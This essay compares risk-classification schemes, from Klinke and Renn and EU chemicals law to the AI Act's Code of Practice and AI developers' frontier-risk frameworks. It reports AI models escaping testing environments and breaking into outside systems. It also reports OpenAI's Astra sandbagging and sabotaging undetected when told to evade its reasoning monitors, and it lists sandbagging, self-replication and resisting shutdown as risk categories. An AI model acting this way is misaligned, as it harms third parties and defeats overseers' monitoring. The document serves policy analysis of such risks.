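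Under this rule, severity alone never leads to precaution. A nuclear meltdown could be disastrous, but Klinke and Renn leave it to risk-based management because engineers can estimate both the damage and the odds. A risk moves into the precautionary classes when the damage itself is poorly understood. Taleb and colleagues also treat nuclear power more leniently than genetically modified crops, but their reason is that a meltdown stays within a region. The two approaches would lead to different decisions about a well-understood technology with a known 1 in 10,000 chance of ending civilisation. Taleb and colleagues would forbid it, whereas in Klinke and Renn's scheme it would seem to be a Damocles risk, unless assessors declared it intolerable at the outset.

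The treatment of Cassandra risks is less convincing, because public discussion is a slow way to stop a harm that scientists are confident is large and likely. Klinke and Renn reason that people lack motivation rather than knowledge, and the history of climate negotiations partly supports this. But a government that already has enough political support to act does not need to wait for the discussion to finish.

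### One chemical, step by step

Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) are a good test because people now know how the story went. Manufacturers sold them from 1929 as insulating fluids for electrical equipment, prizing them because they hardly burn or break down. In 1966 the Swedish chemist Sören Jensen reported finding them in wildlife. Two years later, more than a thousand people in Japan fell ill after eating rice oil contaminated with PCBs. An assessor using the scheme in 1970 could have reasoned as follows:

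1. *Is the risk routine or intolerable?* It is not routine, because PCBs were turning up far from any factory. Nobody could show that enormous damage was likely either, so the risk belongs in the middle group.
2. *How well do scientists know the damage and its probability?* They know that a large dose makes people ill. They do not know what a lifetime of tiny doses does to people or animals. That rules out Damocles and Cyclops, which both require a good idea of the damage.
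3. *Would the damage be widespread, lasting and hard to reverse?* Yes on all three counts, since nobody can filter an ocean. PCBs are therefore a Pandora risk and not a Pythia risk.
4. *Does delay or public alarm change the answer?* The delay is long, but Cassandra requires damage that scientists already consider probable. Medusa requires experts to think the risk small, and many did not.

The result is precaution-based management, which means ending uses that let PCBs escape, searching for substitutes and doing more research. Governments eventually did much of this. The United States banned manufacture in 1979, and a 2001 international treaty committed its members to phasing out the remaining equipment containing PCBs. *Predicting global killer whale population collapse from PCB pollution* (Desforges et al., 2018) still found that the chemicals threatened more than half of the world's killer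 whale populations, which suggests how slowly the damage reverses.

In 1970, another assessor who gave more weight to the Japanese poisoning might have said that the damage from PCBs was known and only its probability was unclear. That would have made PCBs a Cyclops risk, and risk-based management might have meant keeping them out of food while leaving them in transformers. The classes depend on words such as "large" and "unknown", so reasonable people are most likely to disagree at the most important step in the tree.

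Klinke and Renn expect risks to change class as knowledge improves. Research may show that a Pandora risk is less widespread than people feared, or turn a Pythia risk into a Cyclops risk by establishing how bad the damage would be. With enough knowledge and good management, a risk should end up in the routine group. Precaution is therefore meant to be temporary, which suits a fast-moving technology as long as someone has a duty to repeat the classification.

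Klinke and Renn later applied criteria, classes and strategies of this kind to "systemic risks" in *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance* (2006). They use the term for risks with high complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity, and with "ripple effects" beyond the area of the original harm. They think such risks overstretch established risk management. EU law on AI uses the same term more narrowly.

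### Fixed limits for chemicals that last

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH (short for Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), leaves much less to the assessor. It singles out two groups of substances by measurement. *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), the law's official text, defines a "PBT" substance as one that meets separate criteria for persistence, bioaccumulation and toxicity. A "vPvB" substance is very persistent and very bioaccumulative. The limits are:

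| Property | PBT | vPvB |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life in marine water | Over 60 days | Over 60 days |
| Half-life in fresh or estuarine water | Over 40 days | Over 60 days |
| Half-life in marine sediment | Over 180 days | Over 180 days |
| Half-life in fresh or estuarine sediment | Over 120 days | Over 180 days |
| Half-life in soil | Over 120 days | Over 180 days |
| Bioconcentration factor | Over 2,000 | Over 5,000 |
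| Toxicity | Long-term harm to aquatic life at about 0.01 mg per litre or less, or certain hazards to human health | No test |

A substance's half-life is the time it takes for half of it to break down. A substance meets the criterion if its half-life exceeds the limit in any one setting. The bioconcentration factor is the ratio of a substance's concentration in a fish or other aquatic animal to its concentration in the surrounding water. At a factor of 2,000, a kilogram of fish holds 2,000 times as much of the substance as a litre of that water.

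The law is most precautionary in the last column, which has no toxicity test. A substance can qualify as vPvB without any evidence that it has harmed anything. It only has to stay in living things for a very long time, because nobody could remove it if it turned out to be harmful.

Persistence stands in for irreversibility because of simple arithmetic. After a time *t*, the fraction of a substance with half-life *h* that remains is:

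(1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

A year after a factory stops releasing a chemical, almost none is left if its half-life is ten days, and about a quarter remains if its half-life is 180 days. If the half-life is ten years, half of the chemical will remain after a decade whatever the regulator does.

Persistence also hides the size of the problem. If a factory releases one tonne of a substance a day, the amount in the environment rises until as much breaks down each day as the factory adds. It levels off at about 14 tonnes for a ten-day half-life and about 5,300 tonnes for a ten-year half-life. In the second case, only about 350 tonnes would be present after the first year, a fifteenth of the eventual total. A regulator who waited for worrying concentrations before acting would be relying on a figure that would keep rising for decades if releases continued at the same rate.

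Legislators had to set the limits somewhere on a continuous scale, and they set them well short of literal permanence. A substance with a half-life of 180 days is 99% gone in a little over three years, though half-lives vary with conditions and are longer in the cold.

### Why the law omits an estimate of risk

For most chemicals, assessors compare a concentration that seems safe with an estimate of what people and wildlife will encounter. REACH Online's *4.0.: Introduction*, which reproduces part of an annex to the law, explains that assessors cannot do this "with sufficient reliability" for substances over the limits. EMA, the EU's medicines regulator, also concludes that it is impossible to establish a reliable "safe" concentration of such substances in the environment. Their long-term effects are too uncertain, and long-term exposure is too hard to predict.

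REACH therefore replaces the comparison with a duty on companies to minimise emissions and exposure throughout the substance's life, from manufacture to disposal (European Chemicals Agency). The EU may go further and add substances from both groups to the list of those that require authorisation (European Commission, 2011). A listed substance gets a "sunset date", after which companies must stop using it unless the Commission authorises the use (Rauert, 2014, *Proposal for a harmonised PBT identification across different regulatory frameworks*). The rules for biocides are stricter, and authorities generally refuse to authorise products that contain such substances.

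Cost-benefit analysis returns at this last stage. For many hazardous substances, a company can obtain an authorisation by showing that it adequately controls the risk. Article 60 of REACH does not allow this for PBT and vPvB substances. The applicant must instead show that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. The law thus uses fixed limits to assign the burden of proof, then weighs benefits against risk to decide whether the applicant has met it.

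Fixed limits miss hazards that depend on properties they do not cover. The bioconcentration factor describes how animals absorb a chemical from water, but some substances that hardly build up in fish accumulate in mammals through their food. Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, reports that an expert group criticised the criteria for failing to identify these substances. The agency has also proposed a further category for toxic chemicals that travel easily through water. Umweltbundesamt's *The final PMT/vPvM criteria after public consultation* replaces bioaccumulation with mobility for this category, because such chemicals can reach drinking water without building up in any animal.

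The EU has loosened its limits in practice. REACH Online's *Annex XIII* now requires assessors to consider all the relevant evidence together and use expert judgement, especially where they cannot apply the limits directly to the available data. Under ECHA's guidance, a substance that narrowly misses a limit may still qualify on the overall evidence.

ECHA's *Weight-of-evidence in PBT assessment* (2023) lists a more extreme case, a compound called BCPS that the EU identified as very persistent and very bioaccumulative in 2023. Its measured bioconcentration factor in fish was only 82, about a sixtieth of the limit of 5,000, but assessors relied on monitoring data that indicated it was accumulating in people. This was surely the right outcome, but a company that had looked only at the numbers would not have expected it. Even well-justified exceptions reduce the certainty that limits give companies,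 which was the limits' main advantage.

### The EU's list for AI models

The EU also uses a fixed limit for AI, though only to decide which models to examine. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, and since July 2025 they have been able to show this by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted its chapter on safety and security.

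The chairs who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* warn, in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy, that the computing limit may soon be out of date. They wrote the chapter for the roughly five to fifteen companies with the most advanced models, but cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the limit within a few years. Unlike a half-life of 180 days, a computing limit can become outdated, because a training run that was exceptional in 2024 may soon be ordinary. The chairs suggest raising the limit or adding measures of capability.

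The Code names the precautionary principle in a recital, where signatories recognise its importance, particularly for systemic risks where scientific data do "not yet permit a complete assessment". From this, signatories recognise only that they should consider where adoption and research are heading when they identify risks, so that a developer cannot dismiss a danger merely because today's model is too weak or has too few users. A neighbouring recital calls for measures proportionate to the risk. Neither recital puts the burden of proof on the developer, although other parts of the Code come close to doing so.

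Under the AI Act, a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale. The law's definition of "impact on the market" includes harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

The Code then lists six contributing characteristics:

- *Dependence on capability.* The risk grows as models become more capable, or appears only in the most capable ones.
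- *Dependence on reach.* The risk grows with the number of people and businesses that use the model.
- *High velocity.* The harm can arrive faster than people can respond.
- *Compounding or cascading.* The harm can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- *Difficulty of reversal.* The harm is permanent, or would take extraordinary effort, money or time to repair.
- *Asymmetric impact.* A few people or events can cause harm out of all proportion to their number.

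The six characteristics inform the developer's judgement, and a risk need not have all six or any particular one. Under the Rio Declaration, irreversibility is one of two ways a risk can qualify for precaution, but under the Code it is one consideration among several. The Code doesn't assign weights to the characteristics, so two developers could agree on every characteristic of a risk and still disagree about whether it is systemic.

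Four risks are exempt from this step because every signatory must assess them: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, which OpenAI leaves off its own list. For the weapons and cyber categories, the Code's test is whether a model would significantly lower the barriers for attackers or significantly increase the damage they could do.

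For any other risk, the developer has to work through the characteristics. Public mental health is one of the Code's examples of an area to consider. Suppose a developer worries that lonely people will become dependent on its chatbot. The risk clearly grows with reach and could be hard to reverse for some users, but it builds up slowly and does not need a few malicious people to trigger it. It is debatable whether the risk is specific to the most advanced models, since much weaker chatbots can also keep people company. If the developer concludes that it is not, the risk fails an essential test, and the six contributing characteristics cannot make up for that. Even if the harm were large, it would then be left to other laws, if any covered it.

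### From a systemic risk to a decision

Once a developer has identified a systemic risk, it must estimate the probability and severity of the harm. This is ordinary risk management, although the Code allows a rating such as "moderate" in place of a number. The developer also defines tiers of risk by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer must use tiers for the four specified risks, but may choose different criteria for other risks if tiers are unsuitable.

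The Code reintroduces precaution by requiring a safety margin. A developer might decide, for instance, that a model is unacceptable without further safeguards if it can guide a novice through every step of making a known pathogen. If testers find that the model can manage most of the steps, they must allow for the possibility that they failed to draw out its full abilities, that it will improve after the test, or that users will get around its safeguards. The margin serves the same purpose as toxicologists' practice of dividing a safe animal dose by 100, but the Code does not specify its size.

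A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or soon will be, it must take measures before proceeding, such as adding safeguards or withholding, restricting or recalling the model, and then repeat the assessment. Before release, it must also send a report to the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify the signatory's decision and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail.

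This is close to making the developer prove that its model is safe, except that the developer also writes the standard. It chooses the tiers, sets the margin and decides what counts as acceptable, and it does not need the AI Office's approval before it releases the model. The strictness of the Code therefore depends heavily on how the AI Office responds when it finds a justification weak.

### Enforcement since August 2026

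Developers have had legal duties to assess and reduce systemic risk since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The Commission describes the year between as a period of technical dialogue and reports that most of the relevant companies have signed the Code. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, require measures to reduce risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a company solely for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

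The first test came that summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reported that an association of small technology companies had called Europe's response to the first intrusion "silent". A Commission official told the publication that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers.

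By October the tone was firmer. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a report that the AI Office found the documents both companies had voluntarily provided insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the office's first requests went to the developers of the most advanced models and covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

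The Commission has not yet opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to do so, possibly that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

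The AI Act may not cover the two incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. Officials may argue that the companies failed to assess risk properly during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the law reaches that far. The Code covers development before release and lists isolated test environments among the safeguards against a model copying itself to outside systems. But the Code is voluntary, and a signatory's promise cannot by itself extend the scope of the Act.

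If the exemption does cover such tests, the EU's scheme has a large gap, because a rule that applied only after release would not prevent harm during testing. A model that can break into outside systems is dangerous before anyone sells it, and loss of control is one of the four risks that the Code requires developers to assess.

Staffing is another constraint. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the group Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If each developer writes its own standard, officials need the time and skill to challenge those standards.

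### Trees, limits and lists

The three schemes differ most in what they do when evidence is missing.

| | Klinke and Renn | REACH | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of combination | Decision tree | Fixed limits, softened by expert judgement | Three required characteristics and six to weigh, with four risks always included |
| Effect of missing evidence about harm | Moves the risk towards precaution | None for vPvB substances, which need no evidence of harm | Widens the safety margin |
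| Who applies the rule | Government assessors | EU authorities, using companies' data | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision |
| What follows | Containment, substitutes and research | Minimal emissions, and possibly a ban without authorisation | No release until the developer judges the risk acceptable |

A decision tree makes its reasoning easy to follow, because a critic can point to the exact branch where an assessor went wrong. But a small change of opinion at one branch can move a risk into a different class, as with PCBs. With a list, changing one's mind about one characteristic usually shifts the overall judgement only a little. However, it is much harder to show that someone has weighed the characteristics badly, and a developer with a product to release has an obvious reason to weigh them favourably.

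Of the three rules, fixed limits are the hardest to manipulate and the only ones a company can check before it invests in a product. REACH works because persistence is a property of the substance itself, which a chemist can measure as a half-life in a laboratory, and because persistence directly affects whether people could undo a mistake. Two American state laws on AI, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, also use a kind of limit, a number of deaths, but that number describes a disaster that has not happened, so someone must still predict whether a given model could cause it.

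AI has one property that resembles persistence. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, copies will outlast any decision to withdraw them. A regulator can establish this without estimating any probabilities. Publication alone would be a poor test, because it would cover thousands of harmless small models, just as a test for persistence alone would cover sand. REACH avoids that problem by applying its persistence limits only to organic substances and also requiring bioaccumulation. An equivalent rule for AI might require proof of safety before a developer publishes the weights of any model that scores above a set level on tests of dangerous skills. The rule would not cover models that stay on a company's own servers, including those that broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026, so it could replace only part of the Code's list.

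## How AI developers choose which risks to track

In February 2025, Meta published four criteria for deciding which dangers its rules on extreme risks would cover. Two months later, OpenAI adopted a similar list, drawing partly on Meta's, and added a fifth criterion. If a danger meets every criterion, the company tests its models for it and promises to have safeguards ready before releasing a model that could cause the harm. The company leaves other dangers to further research or to its ordinary safety work.

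### The criteria

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) set out four criteria for choosing which risks to track. The second version, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, appeared in April 2026 and keeps all four. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists five criteria.

| Criterion | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can trace a causal path to the harm and simulate at least one scenario along it | Someone can trace a causal path to the harm that runs through frontier AI |
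| Measurable | No separate criterion | OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for harm |
| Severe ("catastrophic" at Meta) | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Net new | Nobody could cause the harm at that scale, as that kind of attacker or at that cost without general-purpose AI | The same, without frontier AI and with tools such as those of 2021 |
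| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to repair it | The same |

The companies differ less over measurement than the table suggests, because Meta can usually test the scenarios it can simulate. Meta says it wants a framework that it can implement and base on evidence. It accepts that some catastrophic harms will not meet the criteria, for example because they unfold gradually or people could partly repair them, and says other processes deal with those.

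Requiring a risk to pass every test can exclude real dangers. If a danger has all five properties and assessors recognise each one 90% of the time, with independent errors, they will select it only 59% of the time. Such a rule produces few false alarms but many misses, which is an odd choice when a miss could do far more harm than a false alarm. The EU's code of practice is less strict, since developers weigh its six contributing characteristics together.

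Meta and OpenAI both defend a short list of risks as a way to concentrate their effort. Meta said in 2025 that it did not want to spread its work across "a wide range of theoretical risks" that its technology might never present. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. This is a fair point about testing, which takes experts and time, because testing three dangers thoroughly may give more protection than testing thirty badly. It is a weaker reason for leaving a danger off the list when a safeguard that takes little effort would work against it without any testing.

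### What "net new" compares

The net new criterion depends on what the company compares its model with. In 2025, Meta compared its model with "existing tools and resources" and did not exclude AI from them. Read literally, this lets the baseline rise with each generation of models. If last year's model could already help a novice make a poison, this year's model would not count as enabling anything new, even if it helped a little more, and neither would next year's. OpenAI avoids this problem by giving 2021, before the public had capable chatbots, as an example of its baseline. In 2026, Meta fixed the problem by adding the words "without access to general-purpose AI".

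Critics also object that the test overlooks AI's contribution to existing dangers. Suppose skilled groups already have a 1% chance each year of carrying out a disastrous attack, and an AI model raises this to 3% by helping them avoid mistakes. The extra two percentage points add as much expected harm as a new danger of equal severity with a 2% yearly chance. But under the test, the added harm isn't net new if the attackers, the cost and the scale stay the same.

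It is less clear how often this matters, because AI that makes an attack more likely to succeed will usually make it cheaper too, and a lower cost is enough to pass the test. OpenAI's thresholds also count some growth in existing dangers. High, the lower of its two levels, covers abilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors", including automation that multiplies the number of familiar cyberattacks. The argument for the test is that a developer prevents little harm by withholding help that anyone can find in a library.

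### OpenAI's second list

OpenAI currently tracks three kinds of AI ability, which it calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Self-improvement means speeding up AI research, including work on the system itself. OpenAI may list other abilities as Research Categories if they could contribute to severe harm but don't meet every criterion for tracking. For these, it studies how the harm might happen, tries to develop tests, and shares summaries of its findings where it can.

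| Research Category | What a model might do | OpenAI's potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is also High or Critical in a Tracked Category |
| Sandbagging | Behave differently in safety tests from how it behaves in use | Find a better way to draw out its abilities, or assume a cautious upper estimate |
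| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources | Move the ability to the Tracked Categories |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive or sabotage the systems that oversee it | Require safeguards that hold up despite this |
| Nuclear and radiological | Help create a radiological threat, or speed up a nuclear one, without detection | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

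Some of these abilities are on the second list because they cause no direct harm. A model that deliberately does badly on a biology test hurts nobody, but OpenAI may not learn that the model can help make a weapon. OpenAI explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that nuclear risk is on the second list because the company cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and because an attacker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment.

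The boundary between the lists is debatable. Until April 2025, OpenAI grouped self-improvement, long-range autonomy and self-replication under one category, model autonomy. It then gave only self-improvement its own tracked category, as a plausible, net new and potentially irremediable risk, and judged that the other two needed more work on how they would cause harm. But OpenAI also describes the consequences of rapid self-improvement as "hard-to-predict", and a model that copies itself and resists shutdown has at least as clear a path to disaster as one that accelerates research. The real difference may be that OpenAI can measure self-improvement by the pace of its own research.

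The law has partly overridden these choices. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's compliance document of May 2026, covers nuclear and radiological weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, whether or not they meet the company's own criteria. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* in 2025 because it did not meet those criteria, a reason thezvi found unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI (2026) still calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It describes its tiers for manipulation and most of those for loss of control as exploratory, so listing a risk has not yet produced a firm threshold for it.

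### What a threshold triggers

Once OpenAI tracks a risk, it sets two capability thresholds for it.

| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
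| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer in 2024 | Fully automates AI research, or for several months delivers a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A model that reaches High in any category needs stronger security against theft. For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before releasing the model outside the company. A model with advanced hacking ability could break out of OpenAI's own controls, so the company must also have safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, before using it internally on a large scale. At Critical, safeguards must cover development too, and in all three categories OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

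OpenAI once used four risk levels but dropped Low and Medium in 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that the company had previously promised not to release any model above medium risk and that experts were split over the change. The new rule is looser, but by less than this suggests, because the old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards were added. A dangerous model could already qualify for release if safeguards lowered its score enough.

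Meta uses three risk levels, and its hacking tests show how a company can act before the evidence is complete. Testers begin with simple puzzles that involve breaking into a single, lightly defended target. If a model solves at least 75% of the puzzles of any one type, with ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates it High and will not deploy it as planned until testers have completed harder, more realistic tests. This temporarily puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release the model, even though the puzzle results don't show that it is dangerous.

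### From "stop development" to "develop with mitigations"

Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model was Critical if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario that could lead to catastrophe and Meta could not reduce that risk in the planned release. At this level, headed "Stop development", Meta would pause and check whether other barriers still stood between the scenario and the catastrophe. If so, it would add the new scenario to its framework and reassess the model. Otherwise, it would stop developing the model until it had found adequate safeguards. Models that gave significant help without making an attack possible were High, a level headed "Do not release". Below Critical, Meta would weigh a model's risks against its benefits, so the Critical threshold also marked where ordinary risk management ended.

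In April 2026 Meta changed these headings to "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". The rules under them have changed less. Meta still says it will continue developing a Critical model only if it has finished its risk assessments and shown that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The summary table is more permissive, because it requires only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels". Anyone holding Meta to its framework would therefore need to know which standard applies.

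The new version is stricter in other ways. A model now reaches Critical if its continued development could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, a much lower threshold than uniquely enabling one. Meta has also added loss of control to its list of risks. The 2025 cybersecurity scenarios involved breaking into companies with excellent defences, while the equivalent scenario now covers targets with typical defences, which most real victims have.

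The most precautionary addition is Meta's, under which a model can reach Critical through "novel catastrophic risks" whose likelihood or severity the company cannot adequately characterise or bound. Its inability to do so is then itself a reason to stop until safeguards are ready.

However, the clause may rarely apply. It is part of the rule for models that uniquely enable a known type of scenario, and the summary table leaves it out. Meta also includes only dangers for which it can define a scenario it can simulate, and a truly novel risk might never meet that condition. The company admits in a footnote that it cannot claim to have anticipated every threat.

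Meta handles loss of control in a way that partly avoids this difficulty. It looks for failures in its ability to evaluate a model before deployment and to monitor it in use, since those abilities could prevent most of the disasters that an uncontrolled AI system might cause. It does not try to list the disasters themselves, many of which it thinks nobody could foresee. Testers can check whether a model recognises when it is being tested or can disable a monitor, even if nobody knows what it would do next. The approach relies on an assumption that Meta states openly and sceptics about AI risk would dispute, which is that an AI system that stops performing as intended would eventually cause catastrophic harm.

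### OpenAI's Astra model

OpenAI's framework was first tested at the Critical level in August 2026. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of test results. OpenAI did not yet claim that Astra had crossed the threshold.

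The framework's instruction to halt development applies to models that reach Critical, but the framework does not specify what to do about one that might have reached it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses this case, stating that the company has, as a precaution, treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. By that practice, the instruction applied from August 7.

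OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It let the rest continue, with automatic monitoring of every task in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, reported that many Astra workloads were still on hold, as was the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. It also described a two-week pause in such training for the company's latest models. That pause followed the July incident in which other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, so the threshold apparently did not trigger it.

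The framework requires OpenAI to halt until it has "specified" adequate safeguards and security controls, so whether this complied depends on how one reads that word. On a lenient reading, OpenAI specified them when it announced stricter controls on August 7, and the halt ended almost as soon as it began. On a strict reading, OpenAI should not have trained Astra further until it had written a full Critical standard. The company said on August 18 that it had spent the preceding weeks defining its stronger requirements, which suggests that some development continued while it was writing them. It had had 16 months since publishing the framework to prepare a standard.

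The strict reading seems closer to the purpose of the rule. A halt that ends when a company announces its own requirements gives very little protection, especially if the company can continue any work it considers safe enough. But OpenAI still made sacrifices. It delayed its most ambitious training run, and it estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also told the public about the problem within a day, which made it possible to compare its conduct with its promises.

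By September, Astra's abilities were no longer in doubt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it escaped the protective barrier of a well-defended web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

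OpenAI decided at the same time that its safeguards were sufficient to release the model, GPT-6 Astra. When testers tried to trick Astra into helping with forbidden hacking, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the models faced very hard tasks and had a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of cases, while Astra never did. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on August 28. It released Astra on September 3, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical capability.

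OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, which counts against this decision. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors that read its written reasoning, it could deliberately do badly on tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. Those monitors were among the safeguards that OpenAI relied on. The company replies that it had instructed the model to behave this way, and that Astra is generally less likely than its predecessor to break rules. That evidence is relevant, but behavioural tests are limited if the model can hide its behaviour during them.

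OpenAI said in August that it needed an approach that went beyond its current *Preparedness Framework*. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Developers would then bear the burden of proof much earlier than release. OpenAI's November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release. No third version of the framework had appeared by early December 2026.

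### Who decides that safeguards are enough

In each of these decisions, the company judged its own product. At OpenAI, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to approve a model. All of these people work for or oversee a business that loses money when it delays a release.

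The staff who assess risks can also lose influence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks in July 2026, the month before the Astra announcement. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a detailed critique of the 2025 version, objects that OpenAI's main standard is almost empty. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is the right demand for any dangerous model but doesn't specify how much risk may remain. The thresholds are similarly vague, since OpenAI doesn't specify whether a model must help 0.01% of novices make a weapon, or all of them, before it counts as High. The critique adds that the earlier framework promised independent audits, a promise it says OpenAI ignored, and that the newer one provides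 for outside review only when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it.

Meta is more specific. As an illustration, it says that a model with dangerous biological knowledge should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test about biological weapons, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical methods of getting around its safeguards. A model could meet the second figure while giving unsafe answers to up to 60% of the questions, so a validated safeguard can be far from proof of safety. Meta says it may require more where the risk is greater. Because Meta publishes its figures, outsiders can at least argue that they are too low.

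Outside assessors have given these frameworks poor marks. In late 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices already in use would have scored only 52%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, which grades companies' conduct as well as their documents, gave no company higher than a C+ overall or a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

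These grades predate the 2026 revisions and depend on how much weight the assessors give each item. A company can also write an excellent framework and ignore it. Still, SaferAI found that the best existing practices add up to 52%, which means many companies could improve considerably just by copying their competitors.

### How Google DeepMind and Anthropic choose

Google DeepMind, which has not published a checklist like Meta's, uses its *Frontier Safety Framework* to identify how a model could foreseeably cause severe harm and the minimum ability it would need to contribute to that harm. The company calls these thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It tests for warning signs before a model reaches one, and once a model has reached it, the company reviews the case for safety before release. By September 2025 the list covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation,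 the automation of AI research and models that might resist human control.

This method gives Google DeepMind more freedom than a set of required criteria would. The company can track manipulation, which OpenAI's criteria exclude, without first showing that the harm would be sudden or impossible to repair. But it is harder for outsiders to tell why Google DeepMind has left a risk out. If OpenAI leaves one out, a critic can ask which of the five criteria the risk fails and dispute the answer.

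Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, originally tied each level of dangerous ability to a set of safeguards, and the company promised to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and relies more on published reports in which the company explains its models' risks and why it accepts them. The policy's main concerns include chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research.

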